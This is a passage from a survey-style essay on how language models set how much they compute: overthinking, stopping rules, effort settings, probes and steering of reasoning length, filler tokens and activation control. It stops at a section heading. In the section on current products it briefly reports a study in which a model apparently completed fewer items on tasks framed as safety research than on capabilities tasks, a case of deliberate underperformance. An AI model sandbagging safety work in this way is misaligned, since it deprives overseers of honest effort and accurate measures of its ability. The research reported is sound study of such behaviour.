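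A correlation across problems also can't show how people and models behave once they are stuck. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the MIT data by comparing attempts at the same problem. On visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, apparently because people abandoned some attempts early. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Intuitive reasoning problems showed the same pattern, but on relational problems the result for the models depended on the method of comparison. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the model results compare models that solved a problem with models that did not.

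A rule such as "continue until an answer looks right" would produce long failed attempts, and so would the bias in GRPO. Neither can be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote more when it was wrong on the relational problems. Whatever the cause, the pattern fits poorly with the idea that models decide how long to think based on the value of computation, because a model that estimated its chance of success should abandon at least some attempts early, as people seem to.

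### Cutting the thinking short

A more direct way to measure overthinking is to interrupt the reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) took complete responses from models that reason about images, cut them off after each line, and had the model answer from each partial response. The shortest partial response that led to a correct answer shows how much reasoning was enough, and for many questions the model needed no reasoning at all.

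Overthinking is reasoning that continues after a model has reached a correct answer. It is verbose if the final answer is still correct and harmful if it is not. For example, the model VL-Rethinker scored 63.0% on the MMStar benchmark when it finished its reasoning, but it would have scored 76.7% if it had stopped as soon as it reached a correct answer. The difference is the 13.7% of questions on which it reached a correct answer but ended with a wrong one. Existing methods for stopping early cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

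Stopping at the first correct prefix requires knowing the correct answer, and the measure also gives the model many chances to be right by luck. If a model guessed afresh among four options at each of five prefixes, at least one guess would be correct 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking in 24% of questions with open answers and 11% of multiple-choice ones, whereas lucky guesses would produce more of it in multiple-choice questions. Some of the lost answers may still have been unstable from the start.

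Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced this problem by collecting 16 answers at each cut and measuring their accuracy, instead of marking a single answer right or wrong. They tested six open language models on mathematics, science and programming, with 16 responses to each question, and cut each response about every 256 tokens. For each response, they found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after that cut, and accuracy was 9.03 percentage points lower at the end than at the cut.

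| Benchmark | Thinking after the best point | Loss of accuracy by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| General mathematics (MATH500) | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 61.4% | 16.98 points |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 59.9% | 12.42 points |

The losses are probably exaggerated. With 16 answers per cut, measurements of a true accuracy of 50% are typically off by about 12 points, so the highest of many measurements will usually be well above 50% even if the true accuracy never changes. There is better evidence of harm in some later stretches of the thinking, where steps that lowered accuracy outnumbered steps that raised it, though most late steps did neither.

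A step that changes nothing can still be worth taking. Suppose a final check corrects an error in one response out of ten and doesn't change the other nine. The check raises accuracy by ten points, which may well be worth the tokens, but measured with hindsight it would count as overthinking nine times out of ten. To show that a model should have stopped, researchers need a rule that does better using only the information available at the time. Guan and colleagues tested three published methods, each of a different kind, and all fell well short of what is possible with hindsight.

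The best stopping point also differs between responses to the same question. The share of thinking that came after this point differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two responses from the same model. When a model should stop therefore depends partly on the reasoning it has already written, which a rule based only on the question can't take into account.

### Who sets the length in current products

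Users have some control over how long commercial models think. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) describes the main options as of September 2026. OpenAI offers an effort setting. Anthropic is replacing a fixed budget of thinking tokens with an adaptive effort setting on its newest models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 takes a token budget. All three companies charge the same rate for thinking tokens as for visible output.

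A budget limits the total amount of thinking, whereas an effort setting lets the model set how long it thinks about each question. The effect of the effort setting varies widely between models. It made little difference to the GPT-OSS models, but *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that, on a series of simple choices, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium effort as at minimal.

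An effort setting resembles a price because it changes how long the model thinks without retraining. But "low" doesn't specify the cost of a token or the value of a correct answer, and the model could have learned a typical length for each level. To pass the test of price response, the model would have to do more, such as correctly adjust how long it thinks when a user states unfamiliar costs and stakes.

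Routers choose a model for each request before any thinking starts. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each request either to a fast model or to one that thinks for longer. A router is a separate system, so its decisions are weak evidence of whether the model can allocate its own computation.

Other outside systems estimate the benefit of computation explicitly. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, trained a predictor of how much reward a model would get on a question with different amounts of computation, and gave more to the questions that would benefit most. One version varies how many answers the model writes before another system selects the best. If each answer is correct with probability $p$ and the selection is perfect, one more answer after the first $k$ raises the chance of success by

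$$p(1-p)^k$$

A second answer therefore adds 9 percentage points when $p$ is 0.9, 21 when it is 0.3 and only 1 when it is 0.01. Most of the extra computation goes to the middle question, and the easy and nearly hopeless ones get little. Allocating computation this way reduced its use by up to 50% across programming, mathematics and dialogue without lowering quality. The predictor comes close to calculating the value of computation, but engineers trained it to do this and gave it control over the budget.

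Within the limits that users and routers set, the model determines how much work it does, and difficulty is not the only influence. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The completion rate measures results rather than computation, so the model may have thought for just as long in both cases.

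## Signals inside reasoning models that set the length of thought

How long a reasoning model thinks depends on the probabilities of the end-of-thinking marker and of the words that delay it. To find what sets these probabilities, researchers have used probes on the model's hidden states to predict how long it will think, and have steered those states to make it think for longer or shorter. Steering works on many models, but it is less clear what the steered states represent.

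### Predicting length before the first thinking token

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began thinking. They trained a probe to predict the number of thinking tokens from this state, using math questions at five difficulty levels and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On new questions, the predictions correlated with the actual lengths at over 0.8.

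Sheng and colleagues interpret this as planning, but the probe could be detecting any feature of a question that correlates with long thinking. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives the example of parity problems, where the reasoning grows with the length of the input, so a probe could predict the length of the reasoning from the model's representation of the input's length alone. The state at the end of the prompt is also the same for every response to a question, so it can't explain why the model thinks longer on one attempt than on another.

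Hidden states contain more information about answer length during the response than at the end of the prompt. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-32B predicted the length of answers to school mathematics questions. At the end of the prompt, its average error was 49.5 tokens, compared with 69.9 for always guessing the median. While the model was writing, the probe's average error in predicting the number of tokens left was 32.8, compared with a baseline of 85.8.

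Models don't seem to get their information about difficulty from learning to reason at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that probes could read difficulty from the prompt no better in reasoning models than in matched models without reasoning training. That training may only have had to link longer thinking to a signal the models already had.

### Steering the length of thinking

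To test whether the hidden state affects length, Sheng and colleagues built a direction for each difficulty level $i$ from 2 to 5:

$$r_i = \bar h_{\text{level } i} - \bar h_{\text{level } 1}$$

Here each $\bar h$ is the average hidden state before thinking starts. The four vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and their lengths grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra thinking. The researchers then added a multiple of the vectors' average at every layer and token. The table shows the results on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, for QwQ-32B and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs.

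| Steering strength | QwQ-32B: tokens | QwQ-32B: accuracy | R1 version, 32B: tokens | R1 version, 32B: accuracy | R1 version, 14B: tokens | R1 version, 14B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6,490 | 48.4% | 266 | 17.4% | 886 | 15.4% |
| −0.1 | 7,368 | 59.4% | 1,613 | 19.1% | 3,910 | 23.2% |
| 0 | 8,088 | 60.6% | 5,881 | 55.8% | 6,366 | 50.8% |
| 0.1 | 8,763 | 60.2% | 6,810 | 59.8% | 5,927 | 51.6% |
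| 0.2 | 9,863 | 55.9% | 7,274 | 54.3% | 5,137 | 50.2% |

In the two larger models, adding the direction lengthened the thinking and subtracting it shortened it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adding and subtracting it both shortened the thinking. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, cites a finding by Hazra and colleagues that steering too strongly can make a model revert to its original behaviour. This may partly explain the result.

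Strong subtraction also harms accuracy. At −0.1 and −0.2, both R1 versions scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the smaller changes are better evidence. Moderate steering towards longer thinking slightly improved accuracy on mathematics. The largest gain was 5.8 percentage points, or 14 more correct responses out of 240, on a competition with 30 questions and eight attempts at each.

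The direction works at least partly through the end-of-thinking marker. Subtracting the direction raised the marker's score and adding it lowered the score, with a much smaller effect on random tokens. Sheng and colleagues then multiplied the marker's score by a constant to see whether changing the score alone would have the same effect as steering. Doubling the score in a 7-billion-parameter model cut the thinking from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but the text after the marker grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. In the other four models, doubling the score changed little. Multiplying it by 0.8 left all five models with almost no correct answers.

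The researchers conclude that changes in the marker's score result from planning rather than cause it, but multiplying the score is too crude a test to establish this. If the score were 30, cutting it by a fifth would divide the marker's odds relative to any other token by $e^6$, or about 400. A fairer control would shift the score by as much as steering does.

Some of the effect could also come from style. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that responses to school mathematics questions were substantially longer when the thinking began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First". The difference persisted when the researchers forced the model to start with a given word. Sheng and colleagues tracked the scores of four words typical of this style, including "Wait" and "Hmm", and found that strong negative steering changed the score of "Alright" by far the most. Their main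 experiments don't compare the direction with a random one of the same size, or with one built from equally difficult questions that lead to different lengths of thinking. The second comparison could separate length from difficulty.

### Difficulty and benefit

The direction contrasts hard questions with easy ones, so the simplest interpretation is that it represents difficulty and that training has linked difficulty to longer thinking. Such a link would allocate tokens poorly, because it would give the most tokens to the hardest questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy on those questions stayed low at every length of reasoning, and that length mattered mainly on questions that a model solved in only some attempts.

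According to *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), reasoning length follows human difficulty ratings and diverges from the model's own success rate, especially at higher reasoning settings. But a probe on the model's hidden states before the response predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. The hidden states therefore contain information that could help direct reasoning to questions whose outcome is in doubt, but reasoning length doesn't closely follow that information.

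Reasoning length may track difficulty only on familiar problems. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), a model reasoned somewhat longer on harder mazes when they resembled its training data, but this relationship disappeared on mazes with a different structure. A signal that lengthens thinking could therefore partly reflect how closely a question resembles training questions with long solutions.

### A measure of progress

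Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, looked for a signal that changes as the model thinks. They labelled each thinking token with its relative position, so that token 500 of 2,000 got 0.25, and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum $\theta \cdot h$ of the last layer's hidden state $h$, to predict this label. The predictions followed the true position well on new problems and with differently worded prompts. They often dropped when the model began to check its work by another method, so the probe was not simply counting tokens. It could still have relied on wording, since phrases such as "so the answer is" usually come late.

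The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of $\theta$ to the last layer's hidden state at every step. With a 512-token limit, this raised the number of mathematics questions a 32-billion-parameter model answered correctly from 36 to 100, mainly because it finished in time more often. With a 2,048-token limit, correct answers rose only from 278 to 284, while wrong ones rose from 2 to 12. A prompt asking for concise reasoning did better, with 316 correct and 5 wrong. Adding strong steering to that prompt reduced correct answers to 300 and raised wrong ones to 37, so steering also ended some thinking that the model still needed.

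Eisenstadt and colleagues conclude that the model actively uses this signal to control its thinking. Their choice of layer makes that hard to establish, because only the output step comes after it. This step multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token. Apart from a rescaling, steering therefore gives

$$W(h + \alpha\theta) = Wh + \alpha W\theta$$

The second term is the same at every position, so steering adds a fixed bonus to some tokens and a fixed penalty to others. If it favoured "so" over "wait", the thinking would get shorter even if nothing in the network used an estimate of progress. The researchers compared steering with the concise prompt and with choosing the shortest of five responses, which tests whether steering is useful but not how it works. Steering along random directions would help test how it works, as would changing the progress signal in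 an earlier layer, where later layers could respond to it.

### Correctness signals that go unused

It would help a model decide when to stop if it represented whether it already has the right answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split a model's responses wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new line of reasoning. They had another language model label each intermediate answer as right or wrong, then trained probes to predict the label from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of each part.

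Given one right and one wrong answer, most probes scored the right one higher more than 70% of the time, and over 90% of the time for a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems. The scores were also mostly well calibrated, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 were right. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems often worked on another. But for one model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored the right answer higher in only 56% of pairs from logic puzzles, where guessing would get 50%. The probes may therefore have picked up signs of correctness specific to each kind of problem.

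Zhang and colleagues then stopped the thinking at the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, an 8-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy of 88.6% and used 19% fewer tokens. With 0.85, it scored 88.2% and used 24% fewer. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was about five points less accurate for a similar number of tokens. The hidden states therefore contained information that would have helped the model decide when to stop, but without this intervention the model kept thinking.

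A simple explanation for this mismatch is the way the models were trained. Five of the six models in the study learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses. Imitation rewards a model for continuing wherever R1 continued, even if the model's hidden states already indicate that the answer is right. Unless training penalizes unnecessary tokens, it doesn't teach a model to use this information to stop.

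As with confidence in early exit, a good stopping rule needs more than the probability that the current answer is right. That probability does limit how much further thinking can gain. If the penalty for each token is 0.001 of the value of a correct answer, an answer with a 95% chance of being right can't justify more than 50 further tokens, because its chance can rise by at most 5 percentage points. But the rule also needs to account for how much further thinking would actually help. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, and further thinking would raise the first to 90% and leave the second unchanged. The model should continue only on the first, although the correctness signal is the same for both.

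Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. Steering along it changed how confident the model's statements were and how often it backtracked. The direction is close to an estimate of the chance of success, and it has some influence on what the model does next.

### How thinking ends

In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) tested whether this kind of signal also controls when thinking stops. They rebuilt the value axis in a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 and compared it with a direction of their own, the halt vector. To build it, they found the point in each successful response where the first token of the correct answer reached a probability of 0.9 and stayed there, then subtracted the average hidden state before that point from the average after it.

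Steering along the halt vector at layer 18 had a correlation of −0.82 with the length of thinking. Steering along the value axis, which represents being on course to succeed, had a correlation of 0.09, so not every change of that size shortens thinking. The result also suggests that, in this model, a signal of likely success didn't control the length of mathematical reasoning. But the researchers built the axis from a guessing game, and another direction might represent success in mathematics better.

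The halt vector doesn't seem to represent a judgement that the answer is ready. Mild steering shortened the thinking by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. Jayabahu and Adeleke point out that the direction separates late positions from early ones, so adding it may push the model towards what it does at the end of a response. A direction built from late and early positions without regard to the answer would test this.

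*Reflection Steering* (2026) found that a direction meant to capture reflection overlapped with activity common to reasoning in general. Steering with the overlap removed cut thinking tokens by an average of 16.9% and largely preserved performance.

In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models after pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero to save computation. Pruned models often failed to stop. With 60% of the weights removed, a 7-billion-parameter model ran out of tokens in 16.8% of its attempts at problems the full model had solved. But when the researchers fed it the full model's reasoning, it gave the end-of-thinking marker a probability of 0.92 at the point where the full model had stopped. The pruned model could still detect when a line of reasoning was finished, but its own reasoning often looped before reaching that point.

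Nguyen and colleagues built a steering direction by having a pruned model continue the same partial response many times and comparing the continuations that ended with those that ran out of tokens. The question and the text so far were identical, so the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. Directions from differently pruned versions of a model resembled one another more than directions from shuffled labels did. Steering made the pruned models finish more often in 16 of 18 tests and improved their average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.7 points. In unpruned models, it shortened responses by only 4.4% on average. The direction therefore appears to help models escape loops more than it controls how long they normally think.

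The &lt;/think&gt; marker doesn't always end the reasoning. Methods such as *ThinkBrake* (2025) insert it once it is nearly as probable as the model's preferred next token. But *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) found that after such an insertion, models often keep reasoning in the answer and later produce the marker again. This happened less often when later tokens were made to attend more to the inserted marker. Continued reasoning may also explain why, when Sheng and colleagues doubled the marker's score, the reasoning model wrote thousands of tokens after it.

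Researchers have identified specific components mainly in cases where the prompt sets how much the model thinks or writes. Some models skip thinking when the prompt contains an empty block of thoughts. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that only five to seven attention heads in each model put at least 10% of their attention on this block. Blocking a small set of heads from attending to it moved the model's predictions on fixed responses towards those it makes when thinking. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes three heads that track how many words remain when the user asks for a sentence of a certain length.

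Training can make stopping depend on the state of the reasoning instead. Jayabahu and Adeleke took 24 problems and found the earliest point in each at which their model, if forced to answer, would be correct. They then trained the lower layers to produce, from that point on, the hidden states that steering with the halt vector would have produced. The trained model thought 20% to 24% less on five sets of new problems without steering, and its accuracy changed by less than three points. The same training with the value axis or a random direction did not have this effect.

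The trained model shortened its thinking more on problems where more of the original thinking had been unnecessary (correlation 0.70, uncertainty range 0.25 to 0.85). It had no access to the correct answers, so it must have learned to use some sign in its own reasoning that it could stop. That sign could be a fixed cue that an answer has appeared, since the researchers used the correct answers to choose the stopping points and never varied how much each token counted against the model.

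## Silent computation on filler tokens and on instruction

Written reasoning carries a language model's intermediate results forward and gives the network more forward passes before the answer. Researchers can separate these two effects by placing filler tokens, such as a row of meaningless dots, between a question and its answer. The dots carry no intermediate results, so if a model answers better with them, it is probably doing useful computation in the hidden states at those positions.

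### Dots in place of reasoning

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that the early language models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens than when they answered immediately. To test whether a transformer could learn to use filler, they trained a small one, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model has to decide whether it contains three strings whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because $1 + 7 + 2 = 10$ and $0 + 3 + 7 = 10$.

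A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. Each dot can add up one pair in one layer and check in the next whether the list contains a string that completes the sum. At the answer position, the model then only has to check whether any dot found a match. On lists of 12, models with dots were right 100% of the time, while models without dots were right 66% of the time despite training for five times as many steps.

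Models trained only on examples with dots reached about 71% on lists of 14, no better than with no dots at all. They learned to use the dots only when half the training examples included the written-out sums of the pairs. These sums don't depend on one another, so the network could learn to compute them silently at the dots. When the written examples used steps that depended on earlier results, the skill did not transfer to the dots. Pfau and colleagues pointed out that the steps in ordinary reasoning mostly do depend on earlier ones, so a language model would have to discover parallel methods without being shown any.

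### Why filler adds parallel work but not depth

In a network with 40 layers, 100 dots add 4,000 layer computations, but the longest chain of dependent steps is still 40 layers. The result from layer 40 at one dot cannot enter layer 1 at the next, because the next input is a dot whatever the network has computed. Attention moves information between positions, but only from a lower layer to a higher one. With 100 tokens of written reasoning, each token can carry a result back to the first layer, so the chain can be about 4,000 layers long.

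Pfau and colleagues give a more general argument. A circuit with constant depth and size polynomial in $n$ can simulate a transformer's forward pass on $n$ tokens. This remains true after adding $n^k$ filler tokens, because a polynomial in $n + n^k$ is still a polynomial in $n$ and the depth stays the same. Filler therefore can't let a transformer solve problems that are beyond such circuits. Deciding whether two points in a large graph are connected is probably one of these problems.

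### Recent models use filler without special training

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler, apparently without any training aimed at it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published in 2025 and 2026. Answering without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro improved from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts when given 300 counting tokens. On competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% with either filler or repeated copies of the problem. The prompt described the filler as extra space to process the problem, but calling it a distraction instead made no difference, so the description doesn't explain the gain.

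Repetition may help because a transformer can attend only to earlier tokens, so the hidden states at the start of a problem can't take into account the question at the end. When the problem is repeated, every position in the second copy can attend to the whole problem. Pfau and colleagues had trained models on a task in which the last token of the input determines how to decode all the others. Repeating the input as filler raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%.

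Brauer and colleagues tested open models on four kinds of question. The models had to add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, add two facts together, identify a letter in a name they first had to recall, or solve a chain of equations. For example, if $ab = 51$ and $da = 2ab - 21$, then $da$ is 81 and $3da - 79$ is 164. Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so the researchers gave it an empty block of thoughts to suppress its written thinking.

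| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | | |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Letter in a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | |
| Chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to process the question. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on letters and not at all on addition.

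The large gain on equations is compatible with the claim that filler adds no depth. Although each equation depends on the result of the one before, the chains are short enough to fit into one pass, and the models sometimes solved them without filler. Using the logit lens, which reads predictions from intermediate layers, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order across layers with and without filler, but were spread over many positions with it. The extra positions seem to make a short chain more reliable without making a longer one possible.

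### What happens at the filler positions

When a question required adding two numerical facts, the first number was readable mainly at the earliest filler positions and the second at later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

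To test whether the answer depends on these hidden states, the researchers paired questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the keys and values at the filler positions from one run into the other. The answer to the question they copied from typically rose from 96th to 11th among all the tokens the model could produce, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On sums of two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, and copying the other 41 had little effect.

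This is strong evidence that the network does useful computation at the filler positions, most likely through the pre-caching that next-token training rewards. It is weaker evidence of strategic allocation. The pattern of early and late positions shows up in averages over many questions, so the network must divide the work in much the same way each time, as it would if it had learned a fixed habit of allocation. The researchers also set the amount of filler. Kimi K2.5 could write its own filler, and 25 counting tokens then raised its accuracy on equations from 28.7% to 45.8%, but only after it was given examples of filler and told not to reason in words. To test whether a model chooses how much filler to use, researchers could let it decide how many dots to write, deduct points for each one, and check whether it writes more dots on equations than on questions where they don't help.

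### Thinking about a word while copying a sentence

Filler experiments leave open what the network computes at the extra positions. In other experiments, the prompt specifies it. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He built a direction $v$ for the word from the hidden state when a prompt asks about it, minus the average for other words. At each token of the copied sentence, he then measured how closely the hidden state $h$ matched this direction:

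$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Every model tested showed a closer match when told to think about the word than when told not to. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the word's representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on the text.

Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the instruction. This looks a little like a response to incentives, because the promise changed a hidden computation without retraining. But the promise also makes clear what the user wants, and the reward was always the same size. A stricter test would vary the size of both a reward and a penalty for thinking about the word.

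The word's appearance in the prompt could explain part of the effect. When Lindsey put the word in positive or negative phrases without an instruction, the gap between the two shrank or disappeared. The instruction therefore matters, but a gap doesn't show how strongly a mention alone activates the word. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a bare mention can activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. An instruction to ignore the concept produced much weaker activation, but still more than prompts that never mentioned it. Much of the activation that looks deliberate may therefore be ordinary priming, and the clearest effect of instructions may be the reduction when the model is told to ignore the concept.

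Priming is a less plausible explanation when the model has to work something out. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence about a painting. They read its hidden states with a tool that ranks words by how much a state tends to promote them in current or later output. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words were "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" at later layers and "seven" at still later ones. Neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt, so the network had done the calculation while copying the sentence.

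A question can also redirect computation without saying what to think about. When the researchers asked the model which part of speech would come next in a passage, "adjective" was among the top words at three positions as the model read the passage. When they asked for the next word instead, "adjective" was never among the top words, although the model correctly answered with an adjective.

### How much control models have

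Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the copying task on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. Every model could strengthen a concept on request, and most could bring it back down to the level it had without any instruction. Nearly all could also follow an instruction to think about it at a given intensity from 1 to 4. This resembles control over computation, but the prompt sets the level, so the model doesn't have to judge how much computation the task is worth.

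The researchers combined six measures of control into a score from 0 to 1. Models scored between 0.059 and 0.538, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and older models, scored highest. No model could confine a concept to a particular layer when asked. Two Olmo models scored between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training and about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training targeted this ability.

The concept's representation was strongest at punctuation and at words such as "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that copying these tokens needs little of the hidden state, which leaves room for other information. They also had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about a concept. As the problems got harder and accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, the concept's representation weakened slightly, and on the hardest problems it was no longer clearly present. Thinking about the concept didn't reduce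 accuracy at any difficulty level. These results would fit a network that prioritizes the main task when capacity is short, but they would also occur if harder problems produced more activity that drowned out the concept. Because thinking about the concept didn't improve the answers, the experiment can't show whether the model directs computation where it helps.

### Learning from feedback on hidden states

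A model would show more independent control if it could discover a useful change in its hidden state from the results alone. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* with a version of neurofeedback, a method in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a measurement of it. They showed models example sentences with labels from a probe on the models' own hidden states, then asked for a new sentence with a given label. The hidden states shifted in the requested direction, with no change to the weights.

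Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the examples show the model what to write. If every sentence with label 1 describes a kind act, a model can write about another kind act, and that text will produce the matching hidden states. They therefore made four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them only the probe's score after each turn. In tests with a sentiment probe, the hidden states drifted towards positive sentiment whether the score rewarded positive states, rewarded negative ones or was random. Across all the tests, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

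*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 42 scores. When the models could write their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But they moved other models' scores by similar amounts when they wrote sentences for those models, so access to their own hidden states gave them no clear advantage.

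With a fixed sentence, the researchers compared instructions to raise and to lower the score, and subtracted the effect of random feedback from each:

$$D = (y_{\text{raise}} - y_{\text{raise}}^{\text{random}}) - (y_{\text{lower}} - y_{\text{lower}}^{\text{random}})$$

Here each $y$ is an average score. After 30 turns, $D$ was largest for Qwen3.5-27B, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Telling the two Qwen models how the score worked made no difference.

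The models probably did better on the copying task because the prompt names a word, which attention heads can copy into later hidden states. When the prompt gives only a score for the last attempt, the model has to find the right internal change by trial and error, and even the best of these models could barely do that.

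## Learned habit or choice: what the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases by which resource is scarce, where the pressure to conserve it comes from, what controls its use, and which of the four criteria the evidence meets.

| Case | Scarce resource | Source of the price | What decides | Training signal | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting units | Repeated steps or loops | Penalty or threshold in training | Trained halting unit | Prediction loss plus penalty | Variation, partial fit, internal cause (by design) |
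| Early exit and layer skipping | Layers per token | Tolerance or quota set by people | Engineer's rule or trained router | Next-token prediction | Variation, partial fit |
| Preparing for later tokens | Width and attention heads | Competing uses of the same capacity | Fixed weights, as far as anyone has shown | Next-token prediction | None shown |
| Planning a rhyme | Capacity at a few positions | Competing uses of the same capacity | Mechanism triggered by place in the line | Mainly next-token prediction | Variation, partial internal cause |
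| Pacing in Sokoban | Computing time before a push | Step penalty and discounting | Unknown | Reinforcement learning | Variation, fit |
| Length of reasoning | Tokens | Length penalty, where there is one | Probabilities of the end marker and of words that delay it | Reinforcement learning or imitation | Variation, partial fit, partial internal cause |
| Filler tokens | Extra positions | None | Researchers | Usually none aimed at filler | None shown |
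| Thinking about a word on request | Room in the hidden state | None | Prompt | None aimed at it | Variation |

No case meets the criterion that the network itself respond, without retraining, to a change in the penalty on computation. Halting units and the Sokoban agent need retraining before they respond to a new penalty, and a reasoning model's effort setting doesn't specify a penalty. In early exit, the user's tolerance works much like a penalty, but the rule that responds to it is outside the network.

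### Where the price comes from

Training doesn't reward an ordinary transformer for finishing early, but its limited capacity still has a price. Let $g_i(c_i)$ be how much purpose $i$ lowers the loss when it gets capacity $c_i$, with diminishing returns. The best division of a total capacity $C$ gives every purpose in use the same marginal gain:

$$g_1'(c_1) = g_2'(c_2) = \dots = \mu, \qquad c_1 + c_2 + \dots = C$$

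Here $\mu$ is the marginal value of capacity, meaning the gain from one more unit in its best use. Nobody sets $\mu$, and the network never has to calculate it. Gradient descent can approach the balance by shifting capacity towards whatever lowers the loss most, averaged over millions of passages.

Training penalizes a network for taking more time only if the setup includes a term for it, such as Graves's ponder cost, the step penalty in Sokoban or the length penalty for reasoning models. Each of these subtracts from the training score for every step or token.

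A deadline can also discourage computation without an explicit penalty. Jensen and colleagues set no penalty for a rollout, but each one took 120 milliseconds out of a 20-second episode. In a maze where the agent could reach the goal every two seconds, it would give up 0.06 rewards per rollout, and in one where it could do so every second, it would give up 0.12. The reward lost to a rollout therefore varied during training, although the duration of a rollout never changed.

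The form of the penalty also affects what a network can learn from it. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that rewards short responses when all the sampled responses to a problem are correct. A model trained this way can simply learn to be brief on easy problems. Another method puts a target length in the prompt and rewards the model for staying close to it. The target can vary between prompts, but the model doesn't have to decide how much to write because the prompt specifies it.

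### What prediction training rewards

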